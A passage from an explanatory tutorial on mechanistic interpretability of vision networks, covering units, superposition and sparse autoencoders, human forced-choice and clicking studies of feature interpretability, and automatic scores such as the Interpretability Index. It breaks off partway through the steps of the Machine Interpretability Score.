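# How to test whether the features of a vision network mean something

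## What is a unit of a vision network, and what would make it meaningful?

A deep vision network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. It works in layers, and each layer computes many simple sums using weights learned from example images. Nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should compute, but researchers keep finding parts of them that seem to stand for something. For example, one part becomes active wherever the image contains a curve, and another wherever it contains a dog's head. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks, grew largely out of research on such parts.

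Whether a network's units mean anything matters in practice because a test score shows how often the network is right but not what it relies on. A network that recognises dogs by their fur can score well and still mistake a furry rug for a dog. Researchers can find this out beforehand only by looking inside the network and correctly naming what they find there. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat the ability to interpret a model as a condition for judging whether it is fair, reliable and trustworthy.

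### From pixels to activations

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the image. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 32 by 32 pixel image and a 5 by 5 filter. Each result is a sum of 75 products (5 × 5 × 3 colours) plus a constant. A filter K pixels wide has W − K + 1 positions across an image W pixels wide, so the results form a 28 by 28 grid. This grid is called an activation map, and each number in it is an activation. Six filters produce six maps, which together become the input to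 the next layer, where each filter covers all six. Between layers, most networks apply a rule called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

A smaller case can be done by hand. Take a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, and two filters of 2 by 2:

```
image        filter A   map A      filter B   map B
0 0 1 1      -1  1      0 2 0       1  1      0 0 0
0 0 1 1      -1  1      0 2 0      -1 -1      0 0 0
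0 0 1 1                 0 1 0                 0 1 2
0 0 0 0
```

Filter A has negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right. In the top left corner, it covers four dark pixels and gives 0. One step to the right, it covers two dark pixels on the left and two bright ones on the right, and gives 2. So it responds to edges with the dark side on the left. On a mirror image of the picture, it would give −2 in the same place, which ReLU would turn into 0. Filter B responds to edges with the bright side on top.

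We often want a single number per map instead of a grid, and we usually get it by averaging the map over all positions. This is a form of what the textbook chapter *Pooling* describes as global pooling. Map A adds up to 5 over nine positions, so its average is 0.56; map B adds up to 3, so its average is 0.33. Averaging loses information about where the response is and how it is spread. Map A's average would be the same if the left edge of the bright patch were one column further left, and a strong response in one corner can give the same average as a faint response everywhere.

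### Units, directions and features

A unit is a single coordinate of a layer's activations, such as a channel or a neuron, that researchers test as one thing. In a convolutional layer, a channel is the output map of one filter. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the whole layer as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes the neuron at one position in this cube from the whole channel. Since the same filter runs at every position, the channel is usually the more natural unit to study, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) follows a common practice in treating each output channel as a separate unit. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network that does not depend on sliding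 filters, also have units in this sense.

After averaging, a layer with N channels describes each image by N numbers. One can think of these as the position of a point in a space with N axes, one axis per unit, which researchers call activation space. The little image above sits at (0.56, 0.33). A direction in this space is an arrow from the origin, and it too has N coordinates, which serve as weights: the response of direction u to image x is

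u₁f₁(x) + u₂f₂(x) + … + u_N f_N(x),

where f₁(x) is the response of the first unit, and so on. Because the units are the axes, every direction is some weighted sum of units, and a single unit is simply the direction whose weights are all zero except for one. With the weights 0.6 and 0.8 the example gives 0.6 × 5/9 + 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.6. This direction responds to both kinds of edge, which neither unit does alone.

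A feature is a unit or a direction that someone proposes as one meaningful element of what the network represents, though usage differs a good deal. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call any scalar function of the input a feature and reserve "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define features purely geometrically and leave it to experiments to determine whether a given feature means anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. Under that definition, researchers can't call a direction a feature until they have done most of the testing, so the looser definition given first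 is more convenient for discussing the tests.

To get a first idea of what a feature responds to, researchers pass a large set of images through the network and look at the handful that produce the strongest response, called the feature's top-activating images. They can also build a synthetic image that activates the feature, though this method has its own difficulties.

### The single-neuron tradition

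The habit of asking what one unit stands for comes from neuroscience. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, trace it to Cajal's doctrine of the single neuron and to experiments in the 1950s, when physiologists began to find neurons that responded reliably and selectively to particular stimuli. In 1953 Barlow reported cells that responded to dots on a contrasting background, and in 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported cells that responded to lines of a particular orientation and width. In 1972 Barlow extended the doctrine to a general view of perception, in which individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. This work led to a picture of vision as a hierarchy, in which early cells extract simple features, later cells combine them, and a single cell at the top, nicknamed a "grandmother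 cell", may stand for a whole object, such as a friend's face.

Convolutional networks descend from the same experiments. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* recounts how Fukushima arranged local detectors in repeated layers in his 1980 Neocognitron, and how LeCun and collaborators later trained networks of this type to read handwritten ZIP codes. Given this history, it is not surprising that people interpret these networks one unit at a time. But many neuroscientists now study codes spread over populations of cells, and He and colleagues report a view in the field that the activity profiles of single neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that whether individual neurons correspond to single concepts remains an open question for both brains and artificial networks.

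One obstacle is the polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A unit can respond to varied pictures without being polysemantic. The same network has a unit that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, and most people would accept "dog head" as one thing. People have to judge whether the things a unit responds to are different enough to count as unrelated.

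Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic units exist. It holds that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose it has to store three features (dog, car and cup) and its activations can be negative. It can place the features 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A photograph with only a dog then gives the activations (1, 0). The dot product of these activations with each feature's direction is 1 for dog and −0.5 for car and cup. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only dog remains. If a dog and a car appear together, the values for both drop to 0.5, so the scheme works well only if the objects rarely appear together. Another drawback is that the first unit's value now changes with all three features. Layers with more units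 have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

The idea is attractive because features in superposition add up. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, whose summed activations are close to those for one picture that shows both. If a layer's activations are a sum of features, one can try to recover the separate features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large set of learned directions. Those directions then become candidate features, alongside the units.

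### Four claims in one label

Suppose, then, that a researcher looks at a unit's top-activating images, sees nothing but dogs, and calls the unit a dog detector. The phrase may carry any of four claims:

- People can predict its responses. Someone who has studied examples can tell which new images will excite the unit.
- The label fits. Across all images, and not only the most exciting ones, the unit is active when there is a dog and inactive when there is none.
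- The network uses the unit as the label suggests. Later layers treat its activity as evidence of a dog, and the output changes accordingly when someone changes that activity.
- It is the right unit to single out. No other unit, direction or group of units is a better candidate for the thing that represents dogs.

These claims are different, and an invented example may help to show how. Suppose channel 17 of a network that names the objects in photographs responds to shaggy brown texture, and its nine top-activating images all show shaggy dogs. A volunteer who studies those images and then has to choose between a terrier and an empty street will pick the terrier every time, so on this test the unit is perfectly predictable. But the volunteer could succeed by matching fur, without using the concept of a dog. Now take 10,000 photographs, 500 of them with dogs, and count the unit as active above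 some threshold. It is active in 600 photographs, but only 300 of these show dogs; the rest show bears, rugs and winter coats. It also misses 200 of the 500 photographs with dogs, mostly those of short-haired dogs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the common criterion that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. By this standard, "dog" is a poor label for channel 17. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a similar case in a real unit. Its synthetic image suggests the top of a dog's head, but the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur, and the images that activate it include a spoon of similar colour and texture.

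A label can correctly describe when a unit is active without helping people predict how strongly it will respond. Suppose channel 17 is active in all 500 dog photographs and in no others, but the strength of its response to a dog depends on a pattern in the pixels too faint for people to notice. "Dog" is then an excellent label for when the unit is active, but a volunteer shown two dogs can only guess which one activates it more.

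Even if a unit's label is perfect, we still don't know how the unit affects the network's output. The weights from channel 17 to later layers might be close to zero, so that switching the channel off would not change how the network names dogs. Or its activity might raise the score for "sled", because many of the training photographs of sleds had dogs in them. In the shaggy version of the unit, the label is poor, but raising the unit's activity may well raise the score for "dog". Anyone checking the network for errors would especially want to know about this case, since the network will call some rugs dogs. Joshi and colleagues, who write about language models, give the general rule that evidence of a correlation between an activation and something else does not justify a claim about what would happen if the activation were changed. Supporting that claim requires intervening on the activation.

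The claim about the right unit is the hardest to pin down. Suppose people can predict channel 17's responses without error, the label "dog" fits it, and the network's score for "dog" falls somewhat when the channel is turned off. A combination of 0.6 times channel 17 plus 0.8 times channel 41 could still separate dogs from everything else just as well, and removing that direction could make the score collapse. Channel 17 would then be only part of the unit that should be called "dog". Barez and colleagues warn that even a direction that passes the tests may be only one of many internal representations of the same concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends that the field borrow two terms from philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal signal that carries a content, and the content is what the signal is about. A researcher can identify the content correctly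 but be mistaken about which signal carries it.

We could also make the opposite mistake and reject a meaningful direction because we can't interpret it. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms. A direction might therefore be exactly the quantity the later layers depend on, and so the right one to single out, even if nobody can name it or predict which images will activate it.

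## Can people predict what will activate a unit?

The claim that people can predict a unit's responses is the easiest of the four to test directly. Researchers show people what excites the unit, then ask them to predict how it responds to new images. Such tests belong to psychophysics, which measures how people respond to controlled stimuli. A group in Tübingen developed the standard test in three experiments between 2020 and 2023. In 2026 another group found that people can partly pass it without knowing what excites the unit.

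### One trial of the forced-choice test

If the unit is a channel, researchers sort a large set of photographs by the channel's average response. The experiments below use photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Both the examples and the test question come from the two ends of the sorted list.

One side of the screen shows nine reference images that excite the channel most, and the other shows nine that excite it least. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one from each end of this ranking. The participant picks the one they think excites the channel more by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. The screen then marks the correct answer. Participants must choose one of the two images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

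For the invented channel 17, which responds to shaggy brown texture, one side of the screen would show nine shaggy dogs and the other might show nine bowls of rice. If the query images are a terrier and another bowl of rice, the right answer is the terrier. Before ReLU a channel's values can be negative, so the images at the bottom of the list are the ones that push the channel furthest below zero, and they can have as much in common as the images at the top. Participants need no knowledge of networks. In the earliest study, lay people were told only that they were looking for the "favorite images" of a computer program.

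One odd photograph could distort the result for a channel, so researchers build many trials for each channel. In the 2023 version, they made 20 trials from the 180 images that activated the channel most strongly. They divided these images by strength into nine bands of 20 and gave each trial one image from each band, so that every trial had a similarly strong set of reference images. The 20 next-strongest images became the query images.

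### Natural images against synthetic ones

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They wanted to compare photographs with feature visualizations as explanations of a unit. Many researchers relied on feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. In theory, such an image isolates what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of the dog. The experiment used the same photographs as queries throughout, but the references were photographs in some trials, synthetic images in others, and absent in the rest.

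Ten people who knew convolutional networks predicted what would activate 45 channels of InceptionV1. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no references. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The synthetic images excited the channels roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so the images that excite a unit most do not necessarily explain it best.

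A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images participants saw. With one exciting reference image and no unexciting ones, they scored 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine of each kind, they scored 91% and 72%. The 13 lay participants did about as well as the 10 experts, so researchers could later recruit large numbers of people online.

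These accuracies are close to an upper bound, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately took the query images from the extremes of activation to make the task as easy as possible. They also say they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how. Some participants explained that if they recognised the query image that belonged with the weakly activating references, they knew the other one had to be right.

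### Predicting what a change will do

A participant can pick a dog over a bowl of rice without knowing which part of the dog excites the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this knowledge more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites the unit and covered part of each with a square patch, placed where it lowered the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. The participant had to say which copy excited the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy with visible eyes.

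The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for each type of reference image. The references were nine exciting images, with no unexciting ones. Participants who saw synthetic images got 67% right. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch got between 66% and 67%. Participants who saw no references still got 60%.

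So the references added about 7 percentage points, and comparing the scores with 50% would have made the references seem more than twice as useful. People can do better than 50% without references because a patch over the main object usually matters more than a patch over the sky. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the more uniform area. Inattention doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

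The result may understate what people know. The patch was always a square with sides 40% as long as the image's, too large to isolate an eye or the edge of an ear. In some photographs, the patch had nearly the same effect on the unit's activation in both positions, and people tended to be more accurate when the difference was larger. To check online testing, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original two-photograph task with 260 online participants and again found a large advantage for natural references, 84% against 65%.

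### Nine models and 767 units

Those experiments studied a single network from 2014. Networks have since become larger and been trained on far more images, which gave researchers reason to hope that their units would be clearer. A larger network has more units, so several features might not have to share one. A network trained on more images also tends to make decisions more like those of people. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether units had become clearer, using nine networks that ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The nine included two vision transformers and a version of the popular network ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input.

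The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. The study covered 767 units in total, including extra units from a follow-up on difficulty. It collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and understanding, but it tested only a small fraction of the networks' units. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost around $25,000, which is one reason researchers have since built automatic versions of the test.

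With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice, and they found none that large. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy at naming objects ranged from about 60% to 85%, but units in the more accurate networks weren't easier to predict from photographs. Photographs were better references than synthetic images on every network where the researchers compared the two.

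A score of 80% depends heavily on the choice of query images. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with captions, the researchers kept the same references and made the queries less extreme. In the easiest of the new conditions, the exciting query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Among 10,000 photographs, that is the one ranked hundredth, so it still excites the unit far more than most. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Some units that people had found easy became hard, and a unit's score on the easy version was not strongly linked to how far its score fell.

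The hundredth image might excite the unit for a different reason than the first nine, which would make the question unfair. The researchers looked at the distribution of responses for 15 units and found a single smooth peak in each, with no separate cluster of very strong responses. But a smooth distribution can still contain images of unrelated things, as it might in a polysemantic unit. Either way, a person who passes the easy test has learned something about the unit's extremes, but the nine most exciting images aren't enough for people to predict the unit in general.

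### Passing by elimination

The unexciting references create another difficulty, because a participant can use them to choose correctly without knowing what the exciting references have in common. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the unexciting references show corn. One query image also shows corn, so the participant correctly picks the other. Some of the participants had described using this method in 2020.

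Colin and colleagues also ran the test after replacing the nine reference images that activate the unit most with images from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. They kept the references that activate it least. If the test measured only knowledge of what activates the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people gave 2,480 answers and were right 60.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, 46 people gave 1,840 answers and were right 53.6% of the time (51.3% to 55.9%). Both intervals are above 50%, and they don't overlap.

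That difference is a problem for comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, which made ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. The table compares the networks again, taking the new baselines into account.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with informative references | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
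| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the remaining room | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking, and Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores can't be used to compare networks. But subtraction is only one way to correct the scores. On ResNet-50, people already get 60% right without useful exciting references, so those references can add at most 40 points. On ViT-B/32, they can add up to 46.4. If the exciting references let people correctly answer a fixed share k of the trials they would otherwise get wrong, then 0.83 = 0.60 + 0.40k for ResNet-50, which gives k = 0.575. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 gives 0.569. With this correction, the two networks are nearly equal, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead.

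Sampling error also matters. The confidence intervals for the baselines alone allow a difference between raw score and baseline of 21.0 to 24.9 points for ResNet-50 and 24.1 to 28.7 for ViT-B/32, and the raw scores of 83% and 80% are uncertain too. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a three-point gap in raw scores, but not much reason to think ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network. It also weakens the 2023 finding that the nine networks are about equal, since unequal baselines could hide real differences of several points.

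Whether answering by elimination counts as cheating depends on the claim being tested. Someone who knows that corn pushes a unit far below zero can predict some of its responses. But people usually look at a unit's exciting images to name what it detects, and knowing that it isn't corn doesn't help them do that. Elimination also doesn't explain all of the participants' success. Participants in 2020 who saw one exciting photograph and no unexciting ones couldn't answer by elimination, and they still scored 73%.

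### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues propose replacing the forced choice with two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong alternative. In one, people click where in a new image they expect the feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features are SAE directions rather than channels because superposition can undermine explanations of single units, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

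The study covers six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning that they were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained broadly as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text. For each network, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They then picked one photograph from each of 559 broad classes of ImageNet and took the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction for that photograph. This made 1,677 trials per network. Some features came up for several photographs, so the trials covered between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

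Participants in both tasks saw a synthetic image of the feature, the nine images that activated it most, and a heatmap for each of the nine. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affect the feature's response. The researchers computed the heatmaps with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the response changes.

For the clicking task, they also computed a heatmap for the new image, which the participant didn't see, and scored the click against it. Let p be the share of pixels in this map that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let m be the share that are no hotter than the map's average value. The score s, which the researchers call localizability, is

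s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (m − p)/m, if p is below m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

Suppose a participant clicks on a pixel at p = 0.9 in a map where m = 0.7. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.83. A click at p = 0.35 in the same map scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.25. In any map, clicking on the hottest pixel scores 1 and clicking on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which makes scores easier to compare across maps than percentiles alone. In a map with one small hot spot, the average heat is higher than the heat of most pixels, so a click at the 70th percentile may be no better than average, while in a more even map it would be well above average.

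A person clicking at random would generally not score 0.5, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes as chance. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. It lands below the average with probability m, in which case its mean score is 0.25; otherwise its mean score is 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 in the example and 0.5 only if m is 0.5. An earlier version of the paper stated that random clicks score 0.5 in expectation, but the revised version omits this.

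A more serious concern is that people don't click at random. The features contribute to the network's prediction, so many are probably active on the main object. A participant who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object might do well, just as people in the occlusion experiment scored 60% without references. Colin and colleagues don't report testing people on the clicking task without explanations. A network whose important features are more often on the main object would have a higher baseline, and the scores would have the same fault as those from the forced choice.

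In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of each feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 300 features per network received roughly three descriptions each. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cropped the area around the point of strongest activation in each of the feature's nine top-activating images, then used CLIP, a model that can compare text with pictures, to measure how well the description matched the crops. A description paired with another feature's crops scores about 0.19, while descriptions paired with their own feature's crops score between 0.13 and 0.35. To measure agreement, they used a language model to calculate how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

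Plausibility is a weaker standard for a label than correctness, because the score covers only the nine images that activate the feature most.

### Six vision transformers compared

About 440 people took part in the two tasks, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave roughly 13,400 responses. The table gives each network's median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100. The last two columns show how often the network names ImageNet photographs correctly and how often it agrees with people about broad similarities between objects. They come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a shorter report on the clicking task.

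| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Broad similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
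| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size. ViT-B scores higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, but it is the only supervised network of that size in the study, so a general conclusion about supervised training rests on one example. The smaller ViT-S is level with CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. The study also used ImageNet images to train the SAEs, choose the features and test the participants, which may favor networks trained to name objects.

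The heatmaps are another weak point because they only estimate where a feature is active. To check them, the researchers scored the same clicks against maps from a different method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed in first place, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The researchers say the broad order stays the same, but the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six networks (p = 0.11). DINOv2 and SigLIP score low under both methods, but the advantage of supervised training is much less certain.

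They also checked whether the SAEs could have produced the result, by training a second SAE for each network from a different random start. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second set. When they kept only these features, no network's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored higher than the other four.

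The plausibility scores span only 0.021, from 0.253 to 0.274. Measured from the baseline of 0.19, SigLIP's descriptions are about a quarter less plausible than those for ViT-S. That gap isn't trivial, but it is hard to say what it means for a person trying to understand a feature. The gap doesn't seem to depend on using CLIP as the judge. The two supervised networks always scored highest and SigLIP always scored lowest when six other models were used instead.

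People's confidence was a poor guide to which network they understood. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. In the 2023 experiment, more confident answers to natural references were usually more accurate for almost every network. So confidence may help separate easy questions from hard ones within one network but still mislead when comparing networks.

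### Capability, locality and human similarity

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores and networks' performance on three tasks: naming the object in a photograph, assigning each pixel to a category, and telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. For localizability, the coefficients were −0.48, −0.54 and 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. They describe interpretability as independent of capability. The result doesn't support the idea that better networks have clearer features because they organise images more sensibly.

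Six networks are too few to support that description. With six points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. A standard 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, which includes a strong trade-off, no relation and a moderate benefit. The three interpretability scores all correlated negatively with both object naming and pixel labelling, most strongly at −0.77. Better networks may have less interpretable features, but these data don't establish it.

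Locality had a much stronger link with the scores. A feature is local if its activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, which gives people something definite to look at. The researchers measured this by applying the Hoyer index to the heatmaps. For a map x with n pixels, the index is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values (heat is never negative here) and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a map with four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give H = (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0, and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. With two hot pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), the index is 0.59. It would be the same if the two hot pixels were at opposite ends of the image, so the index measures how few pixels are hot and not whether they lie together.

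Across the six networks, average locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. However, every stage used the same heatmap method, RISE. Its maps were part of the explanation that people saw, and they were also used to score each click, to choose the crops for judging descriptions, and to measure locality. If RISE happens to produce blurry maps for a certain network, people will get poor hints and the network will get a low locality score, even if its features are clear. The 2023 data don't support a general rule either. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected channels with concentrated activity to be easier to predict, but within each network, a channel's local contrast correlated with its score at only −0.24 to 0.14. The two results may not conflict, because locality could explain differences between networks without explaining differences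 between units in the same network, and the task and the kind of unit were also different.

The other link was with human judgments of similarity. In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and say which is least like the others, and researchers check whether the network's activations lead to the same choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. When the three images differ in fine details, all six networks match people's choices between 83% and 88% of the time, and the small differences between networks don't correlate with interpretability. When the images show different kinds of thing, the networks match people's choices only 41% to 51% of the time, and this rate correlates with localizability at 0.84 and with plausibility and agreement at 0.85. A network that groups objects roughly as people do might well have features that people recognise. On a second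 set of broad judgments, though, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71, and none was significant.

The result is weakened further because the contrast in the paper's title depends a good deal on which correlation coefficient one uses. The paper labels its coefficients as Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the networks. But the published scores give 0.84 for broad similarity and −0.48 for object naming as Pearson correlations, which also depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Ranking the same scores gives about 0.77 and −0.75. The link with human similarity is then no longer significant, and the link with object-naming accuracy is almost as strong in the opposite direction.

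The paper tests 11 properties of the networks against three interpretability scores. Seven of the 33 correlations are significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. But the three scores are closely correlated with each other, so one chance pattern among the networks can produce three significant results. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant after a strict correction, which divides the threshold by 33. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks give little statistical power, and that locality and agreement with human similarity may simply occur together.

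Changing one network and testing it again is a better way to find out whether similarity judgments matter. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (2026), a workshop paper, compares DINOv2 with a version adjusted to match human similarity judgments. People found the adjusted version's features significantly more interpretable than those of the original or DINOv3. Because the two versions of DINOv2 belong to the same family, differences in architecture are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison of six networks. But the adjusted features also tended to be more local and less visually rich. They may have become easier to predict because the network now groups objects more as people do, because each feature covers a smaller area, or because each feature contains less to understand.

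## Can an automatic score replace human judges?

The 2023 experiment with human judges cost about $12,000 for 767 units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) that testing every unit of 835 networks with people would cost more than a billion dollars. An automatic score would also let researchers follow a network's units during training, and perhaps train networks to have clearer units.

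Zimmermann and colleagues published their participants' answers in 2023 so that others could build an automatic score. They first tried to predict the answers from the pattern of a unit's activations. For example, they expected rarely active units to be easier for people to interpret, because such units might respond to something very specific, but found no meaningful relation. The more successful scores compare the images that activate a unit, and rate the unit highly if those images are alike according to a similarity model.

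### Averaging over pairs of top images

The simplest of these scores is the Interpretability Index (II), which Klindt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It takes the M images that activate a feature u most and averages the similarity of all their pairs:

II(u) = 2/(M(M − 1)) × the sum of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over all pairs with j < k.

Klindt and colleagues use five images, which make ten pairs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the Index is 0.8. Suppose instead that three images show cars and two show cats, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 across the groups. Three pairs of cars and one pair of cats score 0.8, and the other six pairs score 0.2, so the Index is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2)/10 = 0.44. (The formula printed in the paper divides by M and also pairs each image with itself. This changes the scale but not the ranking of features.)

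A unit with a low Index isn't necessarily polysemantic. Five images with a moderate similarity of 0.44 between every pair have the same Index as the cars and cats.

The Index also depends on the similarity measure. Klindt and colleagues tried comparing images by average colour and by label, but their main measure is LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers. LPIPS is a distance, so identical images get 0 and lower values mean more similar images. Klindt and colleagues reverse its sign to turn it into a similarity, so the published Index values are negative and −0.0159 is better than −0.0188.

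To check LPIPS against people, the researchers used a program to answer the forced-choice test for units of ResNet-50. For each query image, the program found the most similar of the nine top-activating images, and it picked the query with the closer match. The researchers reported its agreement with the participants as an AUC, which measures how well a score separates two groups. Suppose the program gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two images that people chose, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that they rejected. The chosen image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a chosen and a rejected image, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

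The AUC reached 0.71 at best, and the match was good only in the first two of the network's four stages. This is better than guessing, but far from good enough to replace people. The comparison also tests LPIPS more than the Index, since it doesn't test whether people find features with a higher Index easier to predict. Klindt and colleagues then limited most of their analysis to an early layer, but they used a network that the human experiment hadn't covered, a ResNet-50 trained on the small pictures in ten classes that make up CIFAR-10. The narrow human support for the Index matters because researchers have used it to compare directions with single neurons and to judge a network trained on predicted brain responses.

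### Letting a similarity model take the test

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel follows the human test more closely. It uses the same nine exciting images, E₊, the same nine unexciting ones, E₋, and the same two queries, q₊ and q₋. A similarity model called DreamSim takes the participant's place. DreamSim compares images by the cosine similarity of their representations in several vision networks, which its developers adjusted to match human judgments of similarity. The calculation has four steps:

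1. Average the similarity between a query and the nine images of each set. Call the result s(q, E).
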